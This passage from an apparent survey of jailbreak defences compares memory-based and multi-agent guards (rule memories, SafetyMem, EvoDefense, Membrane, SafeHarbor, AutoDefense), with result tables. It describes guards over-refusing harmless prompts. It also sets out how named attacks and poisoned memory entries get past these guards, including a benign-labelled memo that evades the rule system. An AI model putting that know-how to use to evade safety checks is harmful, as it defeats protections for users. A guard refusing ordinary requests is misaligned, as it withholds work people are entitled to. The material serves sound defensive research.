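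General safety instructions did much less. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests left CodeChameleon's success rates unchanged at 98.0% and 57.0%. The target model seems to need a signal that the particular request is an attack, which a retrieved rule with an order to refuse provides.

The system also worked on the other two target models. CodeChameleon's rates fell from 97.1% and 58.0% to 3.4% and 1.9% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 24.0% and 5.1% to 1.1% and 0.8% on Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. In a separate analysis of the Gemini model, Hu and Hooi divided the stream into batches of 20. After the first batch, the success rate was close to zero for all four attacks.

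Some of the Gemini figures are lower than the test seems to allow. For DeepInception, ReNeLLM and FlipAttack, the rate of harmful answers is 0.1%, but a single successful attack among 520 prompts would be 0.19%. The system has to fail at least once to write its first rule, so averaging several runs could explain the lower figure only if GPT-4o-mini rated some of those failures lower than the system's internal judge did.

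Streaming each attack family separately also makes the task easier, because the same method recurs and the memory doesn't fill up with rules about other methods. In Hu and Hooi's published example of a reused rule, the two DeepInception prompts are identical except for the harmful goal. This is good evidence that a rule carries over to new topics, but a stored template might well have matched the later prompt too. Mixing the attacks and rewording the wrappers would show more about what a written rule adds over a stored template.

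Hu and Hooi also found that lowering the limit on retrieved rules from two to one, or on stored rules from four per label to two, made almost no difference. One good rule may be enough when every attack in the stream uses the same method, so the limits could matter more in a stream that mixes methods.

### What the rules cost and which parts matter

The effect on ordinary tasks was small. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 66.8% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and from 71.8% to 70.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest drop was 2.3 percentage points, for Gemini on GSM8K. Llama's MMLU score rose slightly.

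The system had more trouble with harmless prompts that resemble attacks. On XSTest, over-refusal by Qwen2.5-7B rose from 3.6% with an empty memory to 9.6% after the system had processed all four attack families, which contradicts the paper's abstract, where over-refusal is said not to increase as the memory grows. Hu and Hooi blame the labeller, which mistook phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks. But a wrong label does little harm unless the memory holds a rule for it to trigger, so the memory contributes too.

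The system makes 3.07 times as many model calls as an unprotected model and takes 1.43 times as long. Time increases less than the number of calls, probably because the labeller and policy agent each write only one line. Labelling, policy and reply already account for three calls per prompt, so a judge call for every reply would bring the total to at least four. Either the 3.07 figure leaves out the judge, or the system runs it less often than the published procedure suggests.

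To see which parts mattered, Hu and Hooi removed one at a time and ran CodeChameleon against Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each removal raised the attack success rate substantially:

- Without a policy decision, the target model received the rules only as reminders and still complied with the attack.
- Without selection, the system added all its rules to the prompt, and the model often failed to refuse. Hu and Hooi think it couldn't tell which rules applied. That is a little surprising, since a stream of CodeChameleon attacks should produce few irrelevant rules.
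- Without rule writing, the same attack kept succeeding. The policy agent allows any prompt that triggers no rule, so an empty memory leaves it with nothing to enforce.

The last result shows that this system depends on its memory, but agents in other systems, such as AegisLLM, can judge a prompt without stored rules.

Hu and Hooi also tried an adaptive attack that combined wrappers to avoid triggering the rules. They report that the system remained robust but give no success rate.

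### Attacks that the labeller considers harmless

The system never writes a rule for a prompt labelled "benign", even if the attack succeeds. Suppose an attacker presents the passport request as an office memo, and the labeller finds nothing unusual about the format and returns "benign". The system then skips its rules, and the target model explains the forgery. The judge rates the answer 9, but the memory stays unchanged, so the memo can keep working as long as the labeller repeats its mistake.

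The same applies to a harmful request without any wrapper, because the labeller has instructions to call such requests "benign". The system then relies entirely on the target model to refuse. That was enough for the models Hu and Hooi tested, but would be a poor arrangement for a model with weaker safety training.

The restriction is sensible because without it, if the judge wrongly rated an ordinary answer as harmful, the system could write a rule about an ordinary way of asking questions and start refusing harmless prompts. But a "benign" label combined with a harm rating of 9 is a clear sign that one of the two models made a mistake. An operator could send these cases to a person for review, which would partly close the gap without automatically adding unreliable rules.

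The low success rates suggest that this problem was rare in Hu and Hooi's experiments. But nested stories, encrypted code and reversed text all have a conspicuous format. PAIR's prompts read more like ordinary language and would probably be harder to label.

### SafetyMem's patterns and checking rules

*SafetyMem* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that stores written rules alongside the original attacks. It learns from prompts that already have the correct label, so it doesn't need a judge to discover its mistakes.

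The design is older than the paper's publication date suggests. The system still appears as ShieldLearner in the appendix, and *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), a survey of agent research, had already described ShieldLearner as learning attack patterns and defence rules by trial and error.

One of SafetyMem's two stores contains attack patterns. Each entry has a name, an explanation and a list of example attacks. The system compares a new attack's embedding with those of all stored examples. If the similarity to an example exceeds 0.5, a language model decides whether the new attack belongs to that example's pattern. If the attack doesn't belong, or if no example is similar enough, the model creates a new pattern.

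The other store contains rules for analysing prompts, such as checking for coded language or appeals to sympathy. These rules are a checklist for any prompt, whereas each of Hu and Hooi's rules is an instruction to refuse prompts that use a particular wrapper.

Wang and colleagues filled the stores with 858 attacks from two public collections and used 300 harmless prompts to refine the rules. Whenever SafetyMem misclassified a prompt, a language model reviewed the mistake and changed an existing rule or added a new one. The system then classified the prompt again, for up to three rounds.

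SafetyMem also prepares for attacks that it hasn't seen. When it catches a harmful prompt, a language model reads the current patterns and rules and writes three variants meant to get past them. Any variant that succeeds goes back into the training queue. Hu and Hooi's system, by contrast, learns only after an attack works on the target model. SafetyMem's variants start from known attacks, however, so they may not help much against an unrelated wrapper.

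For a new prompt, the system retrieves the closest pattern and gives it to a language model with the checking rules. The model returns a verdict and its reasons. The memory stays fixed during testing, so the results measure how well SafetyMem uses what it learned beforehand, not how quickly it would adapt after deployment.

### SafetyMem's results

With SafetyMem, standard attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 0.02% of the time on average, down from 22.85% without a defence. The rate was 0.14% with G4D, which uses several agents and looks up background knowledge on Wikipedia. The difference between the two defences matters little in practice. A rate of 0.02% is one success in 5,000, which implies a very large number of trials.

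A more informative test used 483 attacks with carefully hidden intent and 210 harmless prompts, all from a dataset called WildJailbreak. Wang and colleagues selected the attacks by hand and modified some of them. The table gives the results in per cent:

| Target model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, G4D | Attack success, SafetyMem | False alarms, no defence | False alarms, SafetyMem |
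|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.2 | 47.2 | 15.8 | 21.1 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.8 | 38.9 | 10.1 | 19.9 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 89.4 | 49.5 | 18.2 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 39.8 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 11.6 |

SafetyMem stops far more of these attacks than G4D, but between 10% and 18% still succeed. It was also faster than G4D. With Llama 3 8B, SafetyMem took 2.75 seconds per prompt and G4D took 7.20, compared with 1.45 without a defence.

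The false-alarm figures are harder to interpret. SafetyMem roughly halved false alarms on DeepSeek-V3, but a guard that only blocks prompts can't make the target model refuse less often. SafetyMem's analysis may have changed how the model replied, or its verdict may have replaced the model's decision to refuse. SafetyMem had also learned from 300 other harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, which probably gave it an advantage on this test.

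SafetyMem refused fewer of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench than any of the six competing defences. With Llama 3 8B, it refused 21.3% of them, compared with 27.7% for G4D. The comparison doesn't include the undefended model, so it is unclear whether SafetyMem added refusals.

Both stores helped in the WildJailbreak test. With Llama 3 8B, removing the checking rules raised the attack success rate from 15.8% to 28.5%. Removing the patterns raised it to 21.9% and increased false alarms from 12.6% to 29.3%. The stored patterns may therefore be more useful for recognising harmless prompts than for catching attacks. Leaving out the generated variants had a smaller effect, raising attack success to 18.3% and false alarms to 17.6%.

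Two examples in the appendix are less encouraging. One prompt asks for a veterinarian's account of ending a dog's pregnancy to save the dog's life. The other asks for a crime story in which a character considers bribing the police but changes his mind. The guard classifies both prompts as safe without a retrieved pattern but flags them with one, which Wang and colleagues present as successful risk detection. Both prompts look harmless, so the examples could equally illustrate over-refusal caused by a pattern about fictional or hypothetical framing.

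In an earlier experiment, Wang and colleagues increased the number of training attacks from 10 to 100. GPT-3.5-turbo's attack success rate fell from 58.9% to 26.7%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 20.5% to 30.5%. They responded by adding harmless prompts to the training data. They also warn that many public jailbreak collections are too small or repetitive to produce useful general rules.

The patterns and rules are plain text, so an operator can build the memory with one model and use it with another. Wang and colleagues found that memories built by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 improved the defence of smaller models such as Llama 3 8B.

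### EvoDefense turns its memory into training data

Simulated attacks can also fill a memory before real ones occur. *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly attacks a protected model, stores the attempts and uses them to train the guard.

EvoDefense first runs each prompt through a small trained classifier and sends those classified as safe straight to the target model. For the others, a guard based on Qwen3-4B writes a replacement prompt that summarizes the request, lists its risks and gives instructions for a safe answer. The target model receives this text instead of the original wording, so most of the jailbreak wrapper should be gone.

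A separate model then rates the answer from 1 to 10, where 10 is safest. If the rating is below 8.5, the guard gets its recent failures as examples and writes a better replacement prompt. Unlike Hu and Hooi's system, EvoDefense does this before the user sees the answer.

The system stores each prompt with its replacement, answer, rating and a note on what to improve. It files these records under a hash of the original prompt, which is a code calculated from the exact text. A hash can find the same prompt again, but changing one character gives a completely different code, so the memory can't match a reworded attack the way an embedding lookup can.

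The stored attempts are useful mainly for training. EvoDefense pairs better and worse replacement prompts for the same request and fine-tunes the guard to prefer the better ones. Li and colleagues used 80 harmful requests with two attack methods, GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo, which discovers attack strategies automatically. They attacked only Qwen-7B-chat and added 160 harmless prompts for balance.

The guard stayed fixed during the evaluation and had no access to the stored attempts, so the results measure how well a trained guard performs without retrieval from memory.

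The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on 320 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. The original training didn't include PAIR or TAP, a related method that explores several rewrites at once. The last column shows the rates after Li and colleagues trained the system further on TAP.

| Target model | Attack | No defence | EvoDefense | EvoDefense after training on TAP |
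|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | PAIR | 30.6 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| | TAP | 29.1 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| | AutoDAN-Turbo | 29.4 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5-chat | PAIR | 13.1 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| | TAP | 15.6 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| | AutoDAN-Turbo | 10.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | PAIR | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| | TAP | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| | AutoDAN-Turbo | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The original guard worked well on attacks and target models it hadn't trained on, though TAP still succeeded against Gemini 10.3% of the time. Claude-4.5-haiku already resisted most of the attacks, so the guard had little left to improve.

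These figures come from a single round of defence. A second round often helped, for instance reducing PAIR's success rate on Qwen-7B-chat from 8.1% to 2.8%. Further rounds made little consistent difference. The quality of ordinary answers fell slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with an older model's, Gemini's win rate fell from 98.4% to 97.6% and Claude's from 96.8% to 93.6%.

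Li and colleagues also let AutoDAN-Turbo adjust its attacks to the defended system, with up to 20 iterations per request. The defence reduced its success rate on Qwen-7B-chat from 30.5% to 6.3% and roughly doubled the average number of iterations to 15.6. The guard had trained on attacks from the same tool, so an unfamiliar adaptive attack might do better.

Training on TAP prompts brought the clearest improvement. The classifier's miss rate on TAP prompts made for Qwen-7B-chat fell from 15.3% to 0.9%. Its miss rate on PAIR prompts also fell, from 14.7% to 1.3%, probably because the two methods produce similar prompts. A good written rule would also help against more than one attack, but here the operator had to generate examples and retrain the guard.

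## False alarms and poisoned entries in the memory

A guard can catch more attacks as its memory grows, but each new entry may also make it block harmless prompts. In Hu and Hooi's system, for instance, over-refusal more than doubled as the memory filled.

### How false alarms add up

Take a guard that flags a prompt if it matches any stored attack. Suppose that a harmless prompt has a small probability $q$ of matching any given entry by mistake. Suppose also that these matches are independent, so a match with one entry doesn't make a match with another more or less likely. The prompt gets through only if it avoids all $n$ entries, which gives

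$$\text{false-alarm rate}=1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 1 in 10,000, the rate grows like this:

| Entries in memory | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |

To keep the rate at 1% with 1,000 entries, the operator would have to lower $q$ to about 1 in 100,000. A stricter similarity threshold could do that, but the guard would then miss more reworded attacks.

Assuming independence overestimates the false alarm rate, because many entries describe similar attacks. A harmless prompt that matches one entry will often match several, but the guard raises only one false alarm. If all 1,000 entries were near-copies, the rate would stay close to 0.01%. A varied memory is more useful, but its rate is closer to those in the table. A language model that reads the retrieved entries can also dismiss some false matches.

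### Mistakes that stay in the memory

Suppose the judge in Hu and Hooi's system wrongly gives a harmless film scene a harm rating of 8. The system writes a rule against film-crew prompts, and the target model starts refusing screenwriters. The judge correctly gives those refusals low harm ratings, but the system writes rules only after a successful attack, so nothing in this process reveals that the rule is wrong. A missed attack at least produces a harmful answer that the judge can detect. To find wrongly refused prompts, an operator needs other information, such as user complaints or the results of rerunning a set of harmless prompts after each update.

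*MemSecBench* (2026), a general benchmark for memory in AI assistants, lists other ways entries go wrong. An assistant may apply a rule that was right for one task to another where it is wrong. Merging or summarising entries can drop a condition that limited a rule. Deleting a bad entry can leave its effects in place or remove good content along with it.

Old entries can also crowd out useful ones. Many guards retrieve a fixed number of entries, so twenty similar rules about an old persona prompt may fill every slot and leave out the one rule that fits the current attack.

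### Membrane's paired conditions

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, blame false alarms on one-sided memories, which record what to block but not what to allow. Each entry in their system, Membrane, covers both. They call an entry a cell, and it contains:

- an attack profile, with the attack strategy, the action that the prompt asks for and the kind of harm it aims at;
- the conditions that together justify blocking a prompt, and a description of similar but harmless requests that the guard should allow;
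- for assistants that can use tools such as e-mail, the type of action and a condition under which it is safe.

In the props-master example, a cell might have the guard block prompts that use a film job to get working instructions and allow prompts that ask for dialogue. This would explicitly exempt the screenwriter, which Hu and Hooi's rules don't do.

Membrane files cells under eight attack strategies: plain requests, persuasion, personas, splitting, encoding, preparing the model over several turns, hiding the request inside a harmless task, and disguising individual words. A ninth category, "other", covers the rest. A cell's text mostly describes the method, so searching with its embedding should find attacks that use the same method on another topic.

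To build the memory, the system goes through five steps:

1. The guard judges a harmful prompt and a similar harmless one.
2. The system compares the verdicts with the correct labels and notes whether the guard let the harmful prompt through, refused the harmless one or got both right.
3. A language model, the planner, decides whether to create a cell, update one, delete one that misled the guard, or change nothing.
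4. Another call, the writer, fills in the cell from the two prompts.
5. Ordinary program code checks the format and rejects near-duplicates and any new cell beyond a limit of 200.

When a new prompt arrives, Membrane retrieves 15 candidate cells. A language model called the critic discards those that don't apply, and the guard reads the rest before it returns "safe" or "unsafe". If the critic discards every cell, the guard still receives the two closest ones, so an irrelevant cell can influence the verdict.

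The correct labels are a big advantage. A guard in live use doesn't know which prompts are harmful, and users don't supply a harmless counterpart to each attack. For HarmBench, Choi and colleagues had a large language model write the counterparts. Their main results therefore show how well the memory works when the feedback is right, but give little evidence of how mistaken verdicts would affect it.

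### Results on HarmBench and AgentHarm

Choi and colleagues built the memory from 80 HarmBench requests, froze it and tested it on the other 320. They used Qwen3-8B as the target model and as every agent in the guard. They counted any harmful prompt that the guard let through as a successful attack, without checking the target model's answer, so their attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts the guard missed.

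The table gives missed attacks and false alarms, in per cent. GuardReasoner is a classifier trained to reason before giving a verdict, and RAD (Retrieval-Augmented Defense) is an earlier guard with a memory. PAP rewrites requests using persuasion techniques.

| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | GuardReasoner | RAD | Membrane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 41.6 / 3.4 | 21.3 / 6.9 | 36.9 / 3.8 | 16.0 / 4.1 |
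| PAP | 46.9 / 3.4 | 30.9 / 6.9 | 45.9 / 3.4 | 22.3 / 6.1 |
| TAP | 45.3 / 3.4 | 29.1 / 6.9 | 30.0 / 3.1 | 8.2 / 4.9 |
| ReNeLLM | 28.8 / 3.4 | 60.6 / 6.9 | 11.3 / 3.1 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| FlipAttack | 45.0 / 3.4 | 7.8 / 6.9 | 31.3 / 2.8 | 0.0 / 3.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67.2 / 3.4 | 19.1 / 7.2 | 60.6 / 4.4 | 20.5 / 2.9 |

Membrane missed the fewest attacks except on AutoDAN-Turbo, where the difference between it and GuardReasoner is within sampling error. Llama Guard 3 and RAD each raised slightly fewer false alarms than Membrane in five of the six tests. But the harmless prompts were easy to recognize as harmless. Three of the authors rated how harmful 100 of them looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.23.

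AgentHarm contains harmful tasks for assistants that use tools, along with 176 similar harmless tasks. Choi and colleagues used a version in which the assistant describes the action instead of carrying it out. Membrane refused 7–14% of the harmless tasks, compared with 28–85% for four earlier guards.

Membrane also missed far more attacks than some of those guards, letting through 44% of PAIR attacks and 53% of PAP attacks. GuardAgent, which also has a memory, let through 11% and 36%, though it refused 52% of the harmless tasks. Choi and colleagues rank the guards by a version of F1 that gives equal weight to catching attacks and allowing harmless tasks, and Membrane comes first on every attack. An operator might well choose different weights for an assistant that can make payments.

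The 7–14% range also depends on the model. With four other open models, from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B, Membrane refused between 11% and 48% of the harmless tasks in AgentHarm. With Qwen3-32B, the largest of them, it always refused at least 35%. On HarmBench, false alarms stayed below 10% with all four models.

### What the harmless counterparts add

In a separate experiment, Choi and colleagues started with the guard alone and added one part at a time. The table shows the percentages of missed attacks and false alarms, averaged over the six attacks and the undisguised requests.

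| Guard | HarmBench | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.8 / 4.3 | 36.2 / 14.3 |
| Stored prompts with the guard's verdicts | 42.4 / 1.9 | 30.3 / 12.7 |
| One-sided cells | 15.5 / 13.7 | 18.7 / 27.3 |
| Cells with conditions for blocking and allowing | 13.7 / 12.2 | 20.8 / 29.3 |
| The same, written from harmful and harmless pairs | 13.2 / 3.7 | 22.3 / 13.2 |
| The same, with the critic | 11.2 / 3.9 | 21.7 / 14.0 |

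One-sided cells caught many more attacks than stored prompts did, but also raised far more false alarms. Adding a space for exemptions made little difference until the writer had a harmless prompt to base them on. On AgentHarm, the complete system raised about as many false alarms as the guard without a memory and missed fewer attacks.

The memory also reduced false alarms on prompts that Choi and colleagues hadn't written. The guard refused 9.1% of the harmless XSTest prompts with the memory and 16.0% without it. On the hard set of OR-Bench, it refused 33.5% of the harmless prompts with the memory and 56.9% without it. The guard still blocked about 90% of the plainly harmful XSTest prompts. In Hu and Hooi's test, by contrast, over-refusal on XSTest rose as the memory grew. Even with the memory, refusing a third of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set would annoy people who often ask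 such questions.

Choi and colleagues then built the memory from one attack and tested it on the others. On HarmBench, the average F1 was 80.8%, compared with 92.6% when the memory was built from and tested on the same attack. The guard without a memory scored only about 60%, so the memory helped against unfamiliar attacks.

On AgentHarm, F1 fell from 79.2% to 69.5%, which the paper describes as retaining 88% of the score. But the guard without a memory scored 71.5% on the same benchmark. The averages may not cover exactly the same prompts, but on these figures a memory built from one attack gave no clear benefit against another. Transfer to PAP was especially weak.

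### SafeHarbor's tree of rules

*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also stores exemptions, but arranges them in a tree. The upper levels divide the memory into broad risk categories. Each leaf covers a narrower attack pattern and holds a prohibition with a matching exemption. The search finds the clusters closest to a prompt and then the best leaf in each, so it doesn't have to compare the prompt with every rule.

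Liu and colleagues built the tree from 4,956 harmful and 13,793 harmless examples. For each harmful example, the system retrieves the three most similar harmless ones, and a language model writes a rule that forbids the harmful example and permits the harmless ones. An attack starts a new cluster if its similarity to the nearest cluster is below 0.5.

Otherwise, the system decides whether the attack needs its own leaf. It converts the similarity of each attack in the cluster to the cluster's centre into a weight $p_i$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and calculates the entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread:

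$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The system opens a new leaf if adding the attack would raise $H$ by more than 0.7. Otherwise, it merges the new rule into the closest existing leaf.

Liu and colleagues treat a large increase in $H$ as a sign that the attack is new. However, if all $m$ attacks in a cluster are equally similar to its centre, one more such attack raises $H$ by $\log_2\frac{m+1}{m}$. The increase is 1 for a cluster of one attack and 0.58 for a cluster of two. The test may therefore depend more on the cluster's size than on the attack's novelty.

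SafeHarbor combines a new prompt's harm score, from a small trained network, with its similarity to the closest stored harmless example. Clearly harmless prompts skip further checks. For the others, a language model reads the retrieved prohibitions and exemptions and gives a verdict. Liu and colleagues write that most prompts skip the further checks, but with the cautious settings they recommend, only about a quarter of harmless prompts do.

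### Safety and usefulness in SafeHarbor

The table shows results on AgentHarm, in per cent. The last column shows how well the assistant completed the harmless tasks. A-Mem is a general-purpose memory for AI assistants that Liu and colleagues adapted for comparison.

| Target model | Guard | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 58.0 | 50.0 | 44.2 |
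| | Llama Guard 3 | 95.5 | 29.0 | 52.4 |
| | A-Mem | 86.9 | 9.1 | 61.3 |
| | SafeHarbor | 93.2 | 25.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 21.6 | 0.0 | 52.8 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 96.0 | 22.7 | 40.8 |
| | A-Mem | 64.8 | 13.6 | 46.7 |
| | SafeHarbor | 89.2 | 9.1 | 49.4 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, SafeHarbor detected somewhat fewer attacks than Llama Guard 3 but refused far fewer harmless tasks. The GPT-4o results are harder to trust because refusals of harmless tasks fell from 50% without a guard to 29% with Llama Guard 3, and a filter in front of GPT-4o can't make it refuse less. The run without a guard probably used different settings.

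SafeHarbor's effect on false alarms varied widely among newer models. On GPT-5, it raised refusals of harmful tasks from 69.3% to 84.9% and refusals of harmless ones from 2.8% to 5.6%. On Qwen3-32B, it raised refusals of harmful tasks from 40.8% to 94.3%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 1.1% to 17.6%.

The exemptions account for much of SafeHarbor's balance between refusing harmful tasks and allowing harmless ones. Without them, SafeHarbor on Qwen2.5-7B refused 94.3% of harmful tasks and 25.0% of harmless ones. Liu and colleagues also compared judges with and without the retrieved rules. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rules cut false refusals from 42.3% to 12.0% but raised missed attacks from 1.4% to 9.1%. The published instructions for the judge also describe the user as an authorised administrator, which probably makes the judge more lenient whatever the memory contains.

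Replacing the tree with a flat list hurt performance more. Refusals of harmful tasks fell to 48.9%, and refusals of harmless tasks rose to 37.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant rules. In their retrieval test, 78% of the results from an ordinary similarity search were irrelevant, compared with 26% from the tree.

They also measured what happened as the memory grew, using Qwen2.5-7B and a simplified version of the system:

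| Stored attacks | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 87.5% | 19.3% |
| 500 | 86.4% | 15.9% |
| 1,000 | 88.6% | 8.0% |
| 1,500 | 89.2% | 14.2% |
| 2,000 | 89.2% | 14.2% |

False refusals fell at first as the memory grew, probably because each attack was added with an exemption. After 1,000 attacks, false refusals rose again and detection barely improved. The percentages are consistent with a test of 176 harmless tasks. If that was the test size, refusals rose from only 14 to 25, so the exact turning point may be partly due to chance.

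Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to an excess of raw attacks. Merging may also contribute, since the system is instructed to keep the more general of two prohibitions. After many merges, a rule could cover much more than the attacks that led to it.

### When an outsider influences the memory

If a guard learns from incoming prompts, outsiders can influence what it learns. *Rapid Poison* (2026) studied this in a jailbreak classifier that developers keep retraining on newly recorded attacks, a method that Anthropic uses in its safeguards, according to the paper. Corrupting 1% of the training samples made the classifier flag up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless prompt, or miss up to 96% of attacks that contained a particular feature.

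Choi and colleagues tested memory poisoning in Membrane. They built the memory from 80 clean interactions, then added false ones at rates of 10% and 20%. The false entries were meant to make the guard either refuse harmless prompts or allow harmful ones. They all passed through the normal writer and its checks, but the researchers suppressed the guard's usual decisions during the attack to make the test harder.

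With 10% poisoning, almost nothing changed. With 20%, entries meant to cause refusals raised the false-alarm rate from 10.8% to 15.4%. Entries meant to let attacks through raised the share of missed attacks only from 2.1% to 2.5%, but false alarms in that test rose from 5.0% to 9.2%. Choi and colleagues call the performance nearly identical to the clean system's, which is fair for missed attacks but not for false alarms.

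The poisoned cells had little effect partly because the search rarely retrieved them. They made up 2% to 8% of the retrieved cells, and the critic removed 33% to 40% of those. But these figures are averages over a whole test set. Poisoning aimed at one subject could cause many refusals on that subject and hardly change the average. *Rapid Poison* found this kind of damage in classifiers.

The test also leaves out attackers who know how the guard works and can see its memory. Someone with direct access to the memory could add cells without going through the writer and its checks, and Membrane would give those cells the same weight as any others. Choi and colleagues leave access control and monitoring to the operator.

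### Safeguards on what the memory stores

A quarantine would keep each new entry inactive until it passed a check. For example, the operator could rerun a set of harmless prompts with the entry switched on and reject the entry if false alarms increased. But the attack that the entry is meant to stop would keep working during the quarantine. In Membrane, a new cell takes effect immediately, so Choi and colleagues' poisoning test can't measure how much a quarantine would help.

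Removing duplicates keeps similar entries from filling the search results. Membrane rejects a new cell if its cosine distance to an existing one is below 0.15, but Choi and colleagues didn't test the system without this check. Liu and colleagues varied the similarity threshold below which SafeHarbor starts a new cluster and found that 0.5 worked best. Lower thresholds grouped different attacks together, which made the search return more irrelevant rules, and higher ones scattered related attacks across many clusters. An outsider could still get around a duplicate check with entries that differ enough in wording.

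A capacity limit caps the number of possible false matches. But Membrane rejects new cells when the memory is full, so old cells could keep out a rule against a new attack until the planner deletes one. The main tests used at most 80 interactions to build the memory, which never came near its limit of 200. Hu and Hooi saw little change with smaller limits, but only in streams of a single attack method.

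Software can also check where an entry came from or whether it looks unusual. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested both checks on the memory of AI assistants and found that they fail when an attacker takes over a component with permission to write to the memory. A false entry from that component can look normal, and its valid signature shows only which component wrote it, not whether it is true.

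Membrane's critic works later, when the guard reads the memory. It is the only one of these safeguards with a measured effect on poisoned entries in a jailbreak guard. It also increased Membrane's time per HarmBench prompt from 2.3 to 12.9 seconds.

People could also review the written entries, but neither Choi and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested how well reviewers find bad ones. A prohibition that is slightly too broad may look sensible, so reviewers would probably need to see which harmless prompts it blocks.

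## Splitting the guard's work among several agents

A multi-agent guard needs only separate model calls with different instructions, and often all the calls go to the same model. Membrane, for example, uses Qwen3-8B as both its critic and its guard. Each agent receives only the text that the system passes to it. Hu and Hooi built their rule memory with four agents, and MAAG combines its memory with two agents.

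Agents can work together in several ways:

- Pipeline: each agent passes its output to the next, and the last one gives the verdict.
- Vote: several agents judge the same text separately, and the system counts their verdicts.
- Debate: the agents read one another's reasons and can change their verdicts, often over several rounds.
- Draft and review: one agent writes an answer and another checks it before the user sees it.

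Agents that vote independently can't copy one another's mistakes, although they may make the same ones. In a pipeline, the last agent may see little besides what the earlier agents wrote, so it may copy their mistakes.

### AutoDefense's pipeline

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDefense*, built a pipeline that checks the target model's answers. It never sees the user's prompt, because a wrapper that fooled the target model might fool the guard too. The three agents work in a fixed order:

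1. The intention analyser describes the purpose of the answer.
2. The prompt analyser guesses which plain requests could have led to it.
3. The judge uses both analyses to rule the answer valid or invalid.

If the props-master prompt gets the target model to explain passport forgery, the prompt analyser might infer the request "How do I forge a passport?" Without the film-set framing, this question should trigger the judge's own safety training. The system then replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.

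For the main test, Zeng and colleagues collected 1,950 answers from GPT-3.5 to 390 harmful questions. They used an attack prompt with instructions to avoid the usual refusal phrases and start with an agreeable opening. The attack succeeded 55.7% of the time without a guard, 21.3% with the original Llama Guard, and 8.0% with AutoDefense, which used LLaMA-2-13b in every role. AutoDefense therefore missed about one harmful answer in seven.

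A single LLaMA-2-13b agent told to work through all three steps reduced the rate to 9.4%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first agent and its instructions.

### One, two or three agents

Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine models in the guard. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests, in per cent:

| Model in the guard | One agent | Two agents | Three agents |
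|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4 / 4.4 | 12.9 / 1.0 | 14.0 / 1.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 10.9 / 17.2 | 3.5 / 40.3 | 3.1 / 37.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13b | 9.4 / 9.2 | 8.8 / 6.6 | 8.0 / 6.8 |
| LLaMA-2-70b | 11.7 / 3.0 | 10.9 / 5.3 | 6.1 / 13.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.3 / 4.0 | 22.0 / 0.4 | 22.8 / 0.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11.6 / 2.2 | 14.1 / 0.3 | 12.8 / 0.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 13.3 / 37.8 | 18.2 / 5.2 | 22.3 / 2.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | 26.0 / 2.9 | 26.7 / 0.3 | 26.2 / 0.4 |
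| Vicuna-33B | 28.3 / 2.4 | 28.7 / 0.7 | 23.6 / 1.6 |

Only four of the nine models stopped more attacks when used as three agents instead of one. Both rates improved only with Vicuna-33B and LLaMA-2-13b, the model in the headline result. With the other seven, one rate improved while the other got worse, similar to the effect of moving a single classifier's threshold.

Zeng and colleagues' claim that more agents help in most situations holds for accuracy, which rose with six of the nine models. But the published rates imply that about 72% of the answers in this test were harmless, so accuracy depends mostly on how rarely a guard raises false alarms.

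In an independent rerun, Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 as both target model and guard. They applied three attack templates to 390 questions each and had GPT-4.1 decide which answers were harmful. These percentages come from their counts:

| Attack template | Agents | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked |
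|---|---|---|---|
| BetterDan | 1 | 4.3 | 73.0 |
| | 2 | 25.0 | 9.5 |
| | 3 | 26.7 | 1.1 |
| JB | 1 | 2.8 | 62.9 |
| | 2 | 38.1 | 22.9 |
| | 3 | 64.7 | 10.9 |
| AutoDefense's original attack | 1 | 2.6 | 13.5 |
| | 2 | 18.9 | 3.5 |
| | 3 | 21.6 | 1.0 |

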